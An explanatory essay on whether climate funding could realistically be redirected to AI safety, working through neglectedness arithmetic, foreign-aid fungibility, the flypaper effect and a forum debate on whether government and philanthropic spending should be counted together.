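# Could climate funding realistically be redirected to AI safety?

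## Why spending totals are used to rank AI safety above climate change

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, tests of what new models can do, and policy work, but not building AI or applying it to other problems. Climate funding is the money that governments, investors and donors spend or invest to cut greenhouse gas emissions or adapt to warming. Climate work receives many times more money than AI safety, and some philanthropists and researchers treat that gap as a reason to favour AI safety. Spending totals alone are not enough to determine whether any of the climate money could be redirected.

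AI safety funding and climate funding each cover a wide range of activities. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives a fair picture of the AI side, since the grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, provides a large share of the field's philanthropic money. Its grants have supported Cybench, a set of tasks for testing a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks; Redwood Research, which designs safety protocols meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them; and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Climate funding includes state subsidies for wind farms, bank loans to solar developers, sea walls, and donations to the Clean Air Task Force, an American charity that advocates for low-carbon technologies.

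### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The practice of comparing such different problems by their budgets comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence and reasoning which uses of money and time do the most good. According to the topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework for these comparisons around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. The framework scores a problem on scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale (or importance) is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how readily extra effort makes progress on it, and neglectedness is how few resources already go to it.

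Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into arithmetic in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, adopted his version. Each count becomes a ratio, and the ratios multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

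The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done by the next dollar. Economists call this the marginal return, as distinct from the average return on dollars already spent. The last ratio, neglectedness, is the only one of the three that a person can more or less look up. If a field already receives R dollars a year, one more dollar raises its resources by a fraction 1/R, so a small budget automatically gives a high neglectedness score.

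### From low spending to high returns

The inference that the next dollar will do a lot of good in a cause because little money goes there depends on diminishing returns, the tendency of each further dollar in a cause to do less good than the one before. In an explainer on the same forum, Donny Feng draws the relation between money and good done as a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Feng points out that the slope at any point is the marginal return. A field with little money is on the steep part of the curve, where that return is high.

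How steep depends on the shape of the curve, and the formula above has a shape built into it. To treat tractability as a fixed property of a problem is to assume that every 1% rise in resources solves the same share of it, whether the field has a million dollars or a billion. Only a logarithm behaves like that. If B is the benefit so far and R the resources spent, then

B = k log R + c

where c is a constant and k combines scale and tractability. The slope of this curve is k/R. So for two problems with the same k, the value of the next dollar is simply one over existing spending, up to a common factor.

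Cotton-Barratt defends the logarithm for areas made up of many disparate problems, such as a research field, and only "over a reasonable range" of spending. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost about 1 unit each to solve, ten that cost about 10 and ten that cost about 100, all equally valuable. If people solve the cheapest problems first, the first group costs about 10 units, the second 100 and the third 1,000, yet each group yields the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds about as much benefit as the last, and the same reasoning applies to each doubling. Cotton-Barratt describes the result as a large-scale average, which suits a whole field better than any single project in it.

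Suppose two problems are equally large and equally tractable, but the first receives 1,000 units of funding a year and the second receives 1. If the good done is k times the natural logarithm of funding, the marginal returns are k/1,000 and k, so a small gift does 1,000 times as much good in the second. The ratio is a little lower for larger gifts, because the gift itself makes the field less neglected. A whole extra unit doubles the second budget and yields about 0.69k, compared with about 0.001k in the first, a ratio of about 690. For a small gift to do as much good in the first problem, the first problem's scale multiplied by its tractability would have to be 1,000 times that of the second.

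That is a strong result to draw from so few inputs. As R approaches zero, k/R grows without limit, so a problem that receives no money would seem infinitely worth funding. Restricting the formula to a middle range of spending rules this out, but a young field may not have reached that range yet.

### The published comparison

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic funding for climate was about $9–15 billion in 2023, the latest year for which it had data, or about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. The two figures are from different years and neither is current, so the ratio is best read as a recent historical one. It also covers only philanthropy. Including government spending and private investment would put the ratio in the thousands.

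Older comparisons used the wider tally. Their figures are now out of date, but their method is still in use. *Climate change*, Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours, put climate spending at over $640 billion a year and described the problem as far less neglected than the others the organisation prioritises. An earlier edition, quoted by a forum member in *Updated climate change problem profile*, gave a range of $100 billion to $1,000 billion and a neglectedness score of 2 out of 12. Before scoring, 80,000 Hours had cut that range to an "effective" $10–100 billion, on the grounds that much of the money would have been spent anyway, was poorly allocated, or did nothing about the extreme risks of warming. So even people who rely on the comparison have discounted the climate total by a factor of ten before using it.

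The 2022 80,000 Hours profile ranks climate change lower on scale as well as neglectedness. Hilton judged it hundreds of times less likely to cause human extinction directly than risks such as catastrophic pandemics. He guessed that the risk from indirect effects, such as a greater chance of war between great powers in a warmer world, was at most ten times larger than the direct risk. Readers of *Climate change problem profile*, the copy posted to the forum, disputed that guess at length. One objected that the size of the indirect risk can't be inferred from the size of the direct risk. Anyone who agrees with these readers has to rely more on the spending totals to rank climate change below AI safety.

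People draw two conclusions from such figures, and Coefficient Giving draws both. It writes that AI safety "remains underfunded relative to the scale of the risks", and that therefore "adding funding to known opportunities is still very impactful". The first conclusion is about how the world divides its money, while the second is addressed to individual donors.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* states a bold form of the first conclusion (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). It puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and, drawing on a model by the economist Charles Jones, argues that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more, or about $300 billion to $1.5 trillion. Jones finds very large spending justified even in a "selfish" scenario that counts only people now alive. The claim concerns national budgets, so no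 private reader could act on it. The $100 million figure is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's ratio, which implies $450–750 million in philanthropy for the same year. Presumably the two counts define the field differently.

The second conclusion usually arrives as advice. A commenter on the forum copy of the 80,000 Hours profile, who works on climate change, admitted to grimacing when effective altruists bring the subject up, and summed up their pitch: "So come work on an underserved issue like AI or pandemic risk!" That was about careers, but the appeal to donors runs the same way. (The commenter granted that climate makes a sensible point of contrast, and mostly minded the framing.)

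In the stylised example, a planner who controlled all 1,001 units should move money from the crowded problem to the neglected one until each had 500.5. The crowded problem would lose about 0.7k of benefit and the neglected one would gain about 6.2k. A donor with one hundredth of a unit should give it to the neglected problem, but doesn't need to decide how to divide the other 1,001. Both conclusions follow from the same curve, but the planner's is useful only to someone who controls the whole budget.

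Coefficient Giving estimates that it can point new donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. Most of the reasons for this estimate concern the mix of funders. Some policy groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures, and many grantees want only a minority of their income from one source. The estimate compares AI safety grants only with each other, and despite its headline ratio, Coefficient Giving does not claim that a dollar for AI safety does twenty times the good of a dollar for climate. It also has an interest in the answer, because it was recruiting donors.

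### How much weight the totals can bear

The best-known objection came from the climate researcher John Halstead. In June 2021 he answered readers' questions in *Climate change questions for Johannes Ackva and John Halstead*, a thread Luke Freeman opened on the forum. One reader asked why he disagreed with people who say that climate change isn't neglected. Halstead replied that he agreed with them, but thought neglectedness "a bit of a weak steer" when deciding what to work on, because it is one of many determinants of cost-effectiveness. AI safety is more neglected, he wrote, "but I have almost no idea how to make progress on this problem", whereas climate change offers quite a clear path to making a difference. He thought that when the stakes are high, people need to work out directly which cause is more cost-effective.

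In the formula's terms, Halstead denies that k is the same for both problems. How much this matters depends on the size of the spending gap. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability seldom differs between problems by more than a factor of a hundred. If so, a climate advantage in tractability would rarely cancel a spending gap of thousands to one, but it could cancel a gap of 20 to one. At Coefficient Giving's ratio, then, either of two problems of equal scale could rank higher, and the spending totals would not show which.

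Participants in the thread also compared climate charities by dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and one treated a dollar a tonne as a conservative estimate for the Clean Air Task Force. AI safety has no accepted unit of that kind. Halstead added that some parts of climate work, such as nuclear power and carbon capture, are themselves neglected, and Ackva thought the best climate charities were much more than ten times as effective as more conventional ones. A donor who compares AI safety with average climate spending is therefore comparing it with work that no careful climate donor would fund.

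Other critics question the assumption that returns diminish as funding grows. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruism than in a market, where firms take the best opportunities first, and that returns may even increase with funding. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) discusses problems on which little useful work is possible yet. One of its examples is the fair division of resources in outer space. The stakes are enormous and almost nobody works on the problem, but doubling the budget might not solve any meaningful share of it.

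Halstead's remark is five years old, and AI safety has changed since. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that donors had many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because better models had given safety researchers better tools. It could also point to work that others had taken up. Testers now use Cybench on new models before release, and the UK AI Security Institute does the kind of work that Redwood pioneered. This considerably weakens the claim of having "almost no idea how to make progress", but it helps less in comparing AI safety with climate change. Adoption by a government institute is evidence that the work is useful, but it doesn't show how much risk a dollar removes.

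People who use the framework can accept most of this. They reply that neglectedness is a first filter for choosing which problems to study closely when nobody has time to assess them all in detail. Giving What We Can likewise introduces the three questions as an aid to a comparison it calls nearly impossible. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours describes its own search in similar terms. Having decided to look at existential risks, it wanted to know which were the biggest and most neglected, and it observed that climate change receives over ten times more investment than engineered pandemics.

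The filter should carry some weight even with a sceptic. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that anyone who prefers the crowded cause must believe that it is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that there is no feasible way to work on the neglected one. Halstead did believe something like this and gave his reasons, which is about all the filter requires. But the filter only puts AI safety on the shortlist. A donor still has to compare a grant to Redwood Research with one to the Clean Air Task Force, and nobody in the 2021 thread offered a figure for the AI side.

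## What fungibility means and which arguments depend on it

Money is fungible between two uses if a dollar assigned to one can serve the other. The development economist Owen Barder, in *Fungibility and sloppy thinking*, illustrates the strict meaning with barley and wine. Barley is fungible because one sack is much like any other, but wine isn't, because nobody would readily swap a bottle of Margaux for a bottle of Liebfraumilch. Every dollar is fungible in this sense, including those in a climate budget, but that doesn't mean anyone can spend that budget on something else.

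Suppose a foundation has set aside $10 million for climate grants. The money is redirectable to AI safety if someone, probably the foundation's board, has the authority and the willingness to move it there. Now suppose a new donor gives $1 million to a climate charity the foundation supports, and the foundation responds by giving the charity $400,000 less and buying malaria nets with the difference. The charity receives the whole gift, as the donor intended, but has only $600,000 more than it would have had otherwise. That $600,000 is additional, while the other $400,000 has displaced the foundation's money, which donors also call funging.

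### How an earmarked grant frees other money

An earmark is a legal or political rule that ties revenue or a budget line to a purpose. Economists who study foreign aid have long asked how much earmarks achieve, because donors who pay for schools worry that they are in effect paying for soldiers. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) defines fungibility for a government that buys education and defence and receives a grant for education only. Let φ be the share of the grant that the government can treat as ordinary revenue. The grant is fully fungible if φ = 1, not fungible if φ = 0, and partly fungible in between.

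Suppose the government has 100 units of its own and prefers to spend 60% of its money on education and 40% on defence. The donor adds 20 for education. If φ = 0, education gets 80 and defence 40. If φ = 1, the government acts as though it had 120 of its own, so education gets 72 and defence 48. If φ = 0.5, the split is 76 and 44. In all three cases the donor's 20 units pay for schools, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. Any extra defence spending comes from the government's own money, which it would have spent on education without the grant.

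The government can't withdraw more than it was putting in. If the grant were 200, it would like to spend 120 on defence but would have only 100 of its own money. The same limit applies to climate grants. A charity that works only on climate has no other cause to shift its money into, whereas a government or a university has many.

Donors could in principle insist that a recipient keep up its previous spending and add the grant on top. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that this is hard to enforce because revenues in developing countries swing from year to year, several donors may be paying at once, and some aid never passes through the government's budget.

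Their own estimates cover 1971 to 1990. In 14 countries, an extra dollar of aid raised total government spending by $0.95, so hardly any of it went on tax cuts. But governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending in those sectors. Only loans for transport and communication raised spending in their sector by the full amount. In a wider sample of 38 countries, total spending rose by only $0.33 per dollar of aid, and the rest went to tax relief. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, by Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, puts the rise at $0.90 in sub-Saharan Africa. Health aid seems to displace more of governments' own spending. NYU DRI's *Does health aid to governments make governments spend more on health?* (2010) reports a *Lancet* study which found that governments moved between $0.43 and $1.17 of their own money out of health for every dollar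 they received.

It is hard to be confident in any one of these numbers. AidData's *How does foreign aid change public spending in a country* points out that donors often pick sectors where the government has little capacity to spend, so low public spending alongside aid doesn't show that the aid caused it. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* argues that earlier estimates were biased because they mixed aid that appears in the recipient's budget with aid that doesn't. For example, money that a donor pays directly to foreign advisers never shows up as public spending, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the government had diverted it.

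Barder accepts that recipients shift their own money but denies that this depends much on the form of the aid. His partner once gave him Beatles CDs that he would otherwise have bought himself, so he bought a Florence & The Machine album instead. When he gave her a painting she had been planning to buy, she spent the saving on an ornament. The painting was one of a kind, and so not fungible, but the effect was the same. On his account, the effect depends on whether the recipient is willing and able to move its own money. An earmark on one stream of climate money therefore doesn't fix the total that its recipient spends on climate.

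### Why money often stays where it lands

Recipients who could move grant money to other uses often don't. In 1835 the United States government had a surplus and no debt, and Congress decided to share the surplus among the states. Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, note that politicians expected the states to spend the money on public works, and that this expectation conflicts with simple economic theory. A grant to a state makes its citizens richer, so they should want most of it back as lower taxes.

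*The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) summarises research on how government spending responds to grants. An extra dollar of personal income raises government spending by $0.02 to $0.05, but an extra dollar of grants raises it by $0.30 to $1.00. The economist Arthur Okun named this the flypaper effect, because "money seems to stick where it hits". Inman considers several explanations, including misclassified data and voters who misunderstand grants, and thinks the most promising one is political. Citizens cannot write complete contracts with the officials they elect, which leaves officials some freedom to spend grants instead of cutting taxes.

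The best evidence comes from windfalls unrelated to what voters wanted. Inman cites Helen Ladd's study of the extra tax revenue that American states received after the federal tax reform of 1986. The states spent about 40 cents of each windfall dollar, compared with 3 cents of each extra dollar of residents' income. Monica Singhal studied payments to states from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry and found that each dollar raised spending on tobacco control by 20 cents, while residents' income had roughly no effect on it. The source of the money therefore influenced how states used it, though 80 cents of each settlement dollar went elsewhere.

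How long the effect lasts is less clear. Nora Gordon found that American school districts spent all of an increase in federal aid in the first year, but the effect had vanished after three years, and most of the money had gone back to voters through lower local taxes. Helm and Stuhler (2024), in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks*, used German census revisions that changed the grants each municipality was due. After a gain, spending took up to five years to adapt and taxes took more than a decade, so they suggest the flypaper effect may be limited to the short run. *The Flypaper Effect* (2020), an article on school finance, estimates that a dollar of state aid buys only $0.15 of extra education and $0.85 of property tax relief. But the effects that Ladd and Singhal measured persisted. Money probably sticks for some years, and whether it sticks permanently seems to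 vary by place and programme.

The aid and flypaper findings conflict less than they appear to. In the 14-country sample, nearly all the aid stayed with the government, as the flypaper effect would predict, but governments moved their own money between departments. Climate money could likewise be hard to move out of government but fairly easy to move between departments.

Households also tend to spend money on the purpose it was given for. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, followed nearly half a million regular customers of an American grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. SNAP is a federal benefit that can be spent only on groceries. Most recipients already spend more than the benefit on food, so they could use it for groceries they were going to buy anyway and spend the saved cash on something else. But each dollar of benefits raised their food spending by 50 to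 60 cents, while an extra dollar of cash raised it by at most 10 cents. They also shopped less carefully, using fewer coupons and buying fewer store-brand goods, but only for items that SNAP covered.

Hastings and Shapiro explain this by mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate pots and treating each differently. In their model, a household would give up 0.84% of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of straying $100 from its default food spending. A donor with a "climate" pot might feel a similar discomfort, but the study is about groceries and can't show this.

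### The two arguments, premise by premise

The claim that the world should spend less on climate change and more on AI safety needs someone who can act on it. Spelled out, the reallocation argument is:

1. The next dollar spent on AI safety would do more good than the last dollar now spent on climate.
2. Some person or institution controls climate money and can move it to AI safety.
3. The gain would exceed the costs of moving it, such as broken commitments or abandoned projects.

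Therefore that person or institution should move money until the returns are equal or the costs of moving more outweigh the gain.

The marginal argument is addressed to a donor:

1. The donor has money that is not yet committed to any cause.
2. Returns diminish in both causes, and the two are close enough in scale and tractability that AI safety, with its much smaller budget, offers the higher marginal return.
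3. Other funders will not respond to the gift in a way that cancels this advantage.

Therefore the donor should give the next dollar to AI safety.

The marginal argument does not require anyone to redirect climate money. Existing climate funding matters to the argument only because the work it already pays for reduces how much good an additional dollar for climate would do.

The premise about diminishing returns can fail even when the budgets differ enormously. Feng gives the example of alternative proteins, such as cultivated meat, where total returns follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Advocates have helped secure over $2 billion of public money for the field, which makes it look less neglected than campaigns for cage-free eggs. But companies and non-profits in the field think it is still in the early stage, where extra money brings the steep part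 closer. If AI safety were at the same stage, one could infer little from its small budget about what a small gift could do.

The premise about other funders is harder to check, because it concerns people who may not have made up their minds. A large donor can try to ensure that small gifts add to a charity's total funding by "splitting", which means promising to fill only a fixed share of the charity's funding gap. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that this doesn't fully work when gaps carry over from one year to the next. But displaced money isn't lost, and Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, an essay on the charity evaluator, objects to valuing it at zero. An applicant who loses a medical school place to another student still goes on to do something else. Similarly, a donor whose gift displaces money from AI safety should ask what happens to that money.

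### If climate money could never move, or always did

Two extreme cases show how differently the arguments depend on whether funding can be moved. Both cases again assume that climate and AI safety are equally large and tractable problems with logarithmic returns, and that climate has 1,000 units of funding while AI safety has 1.

In the first case, the law permanently prevents any of the 1,000 climate units from being moved. No one could then act on the reallocation argument, but the donor's choice is unchanged, because the next dollar would still do 1,000 times as much good in AI safety as in climate. The locked money lowers the return to further climate spending because of what it buys, and it buys the same things whether or not it could be moved. The lock slightly strengthens the donor's case for AI safety, since it rules out a large shift of climate money into that field later.

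If all money flowed freely to wherever it did the most good, people would move each dollar that could do more elsewhere until marginal returns were equal. Two equally large and tractable problems would then have equal budgets. If climate's budget were 1,000 times that of AI safety, its combined scale and tractability would have to be 1,000 times greater. The next dollar would do equal good in either field, so low spending on AI safety would be no reason to give to it.

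The marginal argument's inference from low spending to a high return therefore depends on money not moving freely to its best use. This is a problem for people who cite the spending gap as a reason to redirect climate money, because the more easily that money could already have moved, the weaker the gap is as evidence of a high return.

Successfully redirecting climate money would also weaken the donor's case. If the law released a tenth of the climate budget and all 100 units went to AI safety, the budgets would be 900 and 101. A dollar spent on AI safety would then do about 9 times as much good as a dollar spent on climate, down from 1,000 times. A donor who expected this transfer soon would have much less reason to hurry.

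### Flexible donors could equalise returns on their own

If enough donors are alert, it may not matter that most climate money cannot be redirected. In a financial market, a fairly small number of alert investors can correct a price even if most shareholders never trade. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) applies a similar idea to philanthropy.

Suppose the law reserves 1,000 units of funding for climate, and flexible donors, who will fund whichever cause seems to do the most good, have another 50. They give 1 to AI safety, 1 to a few overlooked climate charities and 48 to global health. If they have chosen well, the last dollar given to each does equal good. Climate still receives about 1,000 times as much as AI safety, but the next donor would do no more good by giving to AI safety than to those climate charities. The legal restriction explains why climate spending stays high,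 but not why flexible donors gave AI safety only 1 unit.

How much this matters depends on how large the flexible pool is and how well its donors choose. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, those donors should have put all 50 units into AI safety, and the marginal return on AI safety would still have been 20 times that of the locked climate work. A small pool can't close a large gap by itself. But if its donors aren't using it to narrow the gap, either they have misjudged AI safety or they know something about its tractability that the spending totals don't reflect.

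*How efficient is the charitable market* guesses that charity is far less efficient than finance, and notes that the Against Malaria Foundation buys far more health per dollar than the Make-A-Wish Foundation. This is good evidence about donors in general but weaker evidence about cause-flexible donors, since many people who give to Make-A-Wish are presumably cause-committed, meaning they would not give the same money to another cause. Pablo (2022) suggests a more relevant reason for neglect on the EA Forum, which is that protection against global catastrophes may be short of money because people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. He adds that the market becomes more efficient as more philanthropists find such gaps, so this reason should weaken over time. If Coefficient Giving is right that new donors can find better AI safety grants than Good Ventures' marginal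 ones, returns are still unequal even within AI safety.

The objection doesn't defeat the marginal argument but shows that it needs another premise. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that neglect is a useful sign only when its cause is independent of how relevant and tractable the problem is. A donor needs some reason to think that other flexible donors have overlooked AI safety, lack the money to fund it, or want different things, and the climate budget doesn't provide one.

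### What redirection would require

The reallocation argument needs climate money that can actually reach AI safety, and that takes three conditions together:

1. Someone may lawfully move the money.
2. That person would choose to move it.
3. The money would land in AI safety rather than somewhere else.

The legal condition depends on what a holder can do with all its money, so the label on a single grant may not determine whether the condition is met. SNAP recipients can't buy petrol with their benefits, but they can buy it with the cash they save on groceries. Similarly, a government with an earmarked climate grant may be free to shift its other revenue to other uses.

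The flypaper and SNAP studies show why willingness should be treated as a separate condition. In both, people with full authority to move money left much of it where it had landed. A rule that permits a transfer is therefore weak evidence that the transfer will happen. Past decisions by the same kind of holder are better evidence, particularly if they cover enough time to reflect the slow adjustment that Helm and Stuhler found.

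Money taken from climate work would not necessarily go to AI safety, though comparing only the two causes makes this easy to forget. In the 38-country sample, two-thirds of each aid dollar ended up as tax relief, and the school districts Gordon studied also gave most of their extra aid back to taxpayers. A finance ministry that cut a climate programme could cut taxes, repay debt or pay for hospitals, and a foundation that stopped funding climate work could choose any other cause.

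Even strict conditions can leave a sum that matters to a small field. Suppose, for illustration, that the law allows a tenth of climate money to be moved, the people in charge would move a tenth of that, and a tenth of what they moved would reach AI safety. AI safety would then receive a thousandth of all climate money. That would double the AI safety budget if climate spending is 1,000 times as large, but add only 2% if it is 20 times as large, as in Coefficient Giving's count of philanthropy alone.

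## Whether government money and private gifts should be counted together

A donor can compare climate and AI safety by philanthropy alone or by public and private spending together. The right comparison depends on whether a large public budget makes private gifts to the same cause less effective. People who make the marginal argument usually assume that it does.

Johannes Ackva and Vasco Grilo argued about this on the EA Forum in a discussion of nuclear war, but their disagreement also applies to climate. Ackva manages the climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises philanthropists. Grilo had written *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024), which concludes that donors who want to prevent human extinction should fund work on AI rather than on nuclear war.

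### The exchange between Ackva and Grilo

Grilo multiplied the ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk by the ratio of nuclear to AI safety spending, counting money from all sources. He put the annual risk of extinction from AI at 0.001%, about 1.7 million times his estimate for nuclear war. For spending on nuclear risk he used $4.04 billion a year, the mean of a distribution he fitted to 80,000 Hours' guess of $1–10 billion. That is about 51 times the 2023 figure of $79.8 million he used for AI safety.

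Ackva objected to adding the sources together. He wrote that philanthropic, private and government dollars are not fungible because each kind of funder can do things the others can't. He also suspected that the AI figure left out safety work at companies.

Grilo conceded the second point. Adding $32 million from four AI companies and $2 million from individual donors brought his AI total to $114 million and cut the ratio to 35. He did not change his position on the first point. If two problems both receive little philanthropy but governments spend heavily on one of them, he would expect that one to be less pressing, though by less than the raw totals suggest. He added that anyone who counts only one source of money should also count only the part of the problem that source can address, which will tend to be small if the source spends little.

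Ackva answered that nuclear security has large government budgets but almost no civil society spending, so "many obvious things are not done" and a donor should expect high returns. He called the 80,000 Hours range a wild guess. He thought an equally generous count for AI could also reach billions, since it would include the officials who regulate technology. He still expected Grilo's basic conclusion to hold.

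Grilo asked for empirical evidence, because an obvious project may lack money for a reason that isn't obvious, and one can always find a neglected corner of a well-funded problem. He would presume that returns diminish with total spending, because otherwise governments would fund the philanthropic projects themselves. He defended the nuclear figure by noting that it was under 5% of the $82.9 billion spent on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons in 2022. On AI, he accepted that regulators should be counted, and guessed that their useful contribution was still small but would become very significant within years or decades.

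Ackva replied that the claim about governments was the crux. In fields with large public budgets, he wrote, the most valuable philanthropy probably consists of "challenging / advising / informationally lobbying the government", which governments cannot fund for themselves. He added that a rise in public funding could make private gifts more valuable if the extra money does nothing to reduce a risk but donors can influence how governments spend it. He offered no data for this, and the exchange ended there.

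The dispute made little difference in its original setting, because Grilo's calculation would still favour AI by a factor of 1.7 million without the spending ratio. It matters much more in the comparison with climate, where the spending ratio accounts for a large part of the result.

### The two positions as formulas

Economists call two inputs perfect substitutes if each does exactly the other's job, like petrol from two filling stations. Complements raise each other's value, like a printer and ink. Let G be public spending on a problem, P private giving and k, as before, the problem's scale times its tractability. If public and private money are perfect substitutes, only their sum matters:

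return to the next private dollar = k ÷ (G + P)

If they are complements, one simple formula is:

return to the next private dollar = s × k × (G ÷ G₀)^a ÷ P

Here G₀ is today's public budget, and s is the share of the problem that only private money can work on. The exponent a measures how strongly public money raises the value of private work. If a = 0, the size of the public budget makes no difference to the donor, and if a = 1, doubling the budget doubles the return to a gift. Ackva and Grilo argued in words, so this formula is only one way to express Ackva's argument.

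In a press remark reprinted in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), Ackva put philanthropy at "about 1/200th of climate spending overall". That suggests setting P at 1 and G at 200, although that total includes investment by companies and households as well as public money. The table sets s at a tenth purely for illustration.

| Public money | Private money | Return if perfect substitutes | Return if complements, a = 0 | Return if complements, a = 1 |
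|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.005k | 0.10k | 0.10k |
| 400 | 1 | 0.0025k | 0.10k | 0.20k |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01k | 0.10k | 0.05k |
| 200 | 2 | 0.005k | 0.05k | 0.05k |

At today's budgets, a gift does 20 times as much good if the two kinds of money are complements. That factor depends entirely on s. If s were 1/201, which is private money's share of the total, both formulas would give k/201. Grilo makes this point about counting only one source. A source that supplies half a percent of the money may be able to address only half a percent of the problem. Ackva has to assume that private money can influence far more than its share. This is plausible for advocacy, since a successful campaign changes what the other 200 units buy.

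The last row matters for anyone using Ackva's argument as a general case for climate giving. If public and private money are substitutes, a second unit of private money hardly changes the return, but if they are complements, it halves the return. Ackva's own work fits the second pattern. In *Guide to the changing landscape of climate philanthropy*, Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) expected foundation giving to almost double in a year from roughly $2 billion, and warned that the average funding gap had probably become less valuable to fill. An extra $2 billion would be too small to notice next to all climate spending.

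### Nuclear security as a test

Nuclear security is a good test of the two positions because states spend far more on it than donors do. Grilo quoted an 80,000 Hours estimate that philanthropists spent $57–190 million on nuclear risk in 2021. His $4.04 billion total is 21 to 71 times that.

Private money in the field pays for a fairly narrow set of activities. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports policy research, training for technical experts who may go into government, and unofficial talks between people from rival powers. Governments already pay for research and training, so private grants for these may partly duplicate public spending. The talks are harder for a state to replace, because people can speak more freely when they don't represent a government. But Longview values the talks for keeping channels open when official diplomacy is frozen. If they are worth most when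 governments are doing the least, they complement public spending less than they might seem to.

A consortium that Longview helped to found received nearly 500 applications in its first funding round. It considered more than $68 million in proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million, or about 8 cents for every dollar of promising work. This supports Ackva's claim that much remains undone, but it doesn't show whether the undone work would achieve much, which was Grilo's question. The funders themselves judged which proposals were promising, before anyone had done the work.

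The departure of the field's largest private funder, the MacArthur Foundation, could have been a better test. Its 2020 decision to withdraw cut philanthropic funding from about $50 million a year to $30 million (a lower count than Grilo quoted). The value of the next private dollar should have risen by two-thirds if returns depend on private money alone, but by only about half a percent if they depend on private and government money combined. Nobody seems to have measured what comparable grants achieved before and after. Evaluators commissioned by MacArthur found no clear path from its grants on weapons-usable material to its long-term goals, but they warned readers not to treat this as a verdict on the whole field.

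Another participant in Grilo's thread agreed that AI should come first, but thought a highly leveraged way to reduce the chance of nuclear war could have a big impact on future generations, though they called such opportunities "extremely scarce". If they are that scarce, Ackva could be right about the few best nuclear security grants and Grilo closer to right about the rest.

### What would count as AI safety spending

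If government and company money belongs in the climate total, it belongs in the AI total too. Grilo's $114 million combined several kinds of money, including grants from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and from philanthropic funders. The figure is for 2023 and is too old to use as a current estimate, but it shows how much the comparison depends on which spending is counted. If including regulators' costs had raised the AI total to $4.04 billion, the ratio of nuclear risk spending to AI spending would have fallen from 35:1 to 1:1.

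There is no obvious limit to what counts as spending on a cause. One forum user proposed that all of Alphabet's operating expenses, $203 billion in 2022, could count as AI safety spending, because the company wants to avoid ending the world and its programmers work to make code do what they want. Another user replied that specialists in catastrophic risk do very different work from typical Google staff. The reply seems right, but the same objection applies to climate totals, which include wind farms that investors would often build to sell electricity even if they had no concern for the climate.

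Climate and AI safety spending should at least be counted by the same rule. A broad count would include wind farms and the work companies do to stop their models from misbehaving, even if they do it to make a product they can sell. A narrow count would include only money spent mainly to reduce climate or AI risk, and would shrink both totals. Counting every wind farm but only a short list of AI safety grants overstates the gap between the two.

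Ackva's argument about governments also applies to AI companies. A company that pays for research on making its models safer may be funding the same work as a donor who pays an academic to study the same technique. But the company can't credibly pay for independent criticism of itself. A large rise in company safety budgets would therefore lower the return on private gifts for technical research much more than on gifts for independent criticism.

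### Evidence that could decide between them

The US government's retreat from climate policy offers a partial test. Public cuts should make private gifts more valuable if public and private money are substitutes, and less valuable if they are complements and a is above zero.

The Bezos Earth Fund committed more than $37 million to help electrify every American school bus by 2030, while federal incentives supported the same goal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (2026), the government then delayed or halted its support. The fund's later grants for the buses came to only $6 million, and barely more than 1% of the national fleet is electric. Tom Taylor, the fund's chief executive, said the fund could not fill in for the US government. Founders Pledge also held back some larger grants in early 2025, because it had planned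 on agencies staying intact and Congress controlling spending.

Both funders acted as though their money worked better alongside public money, but they may have been wrong about what their grants would achieve. The Earth Fund is also a poor test case because it has been slow everywhere and has allocated only 28% of the $10 billion it promised.

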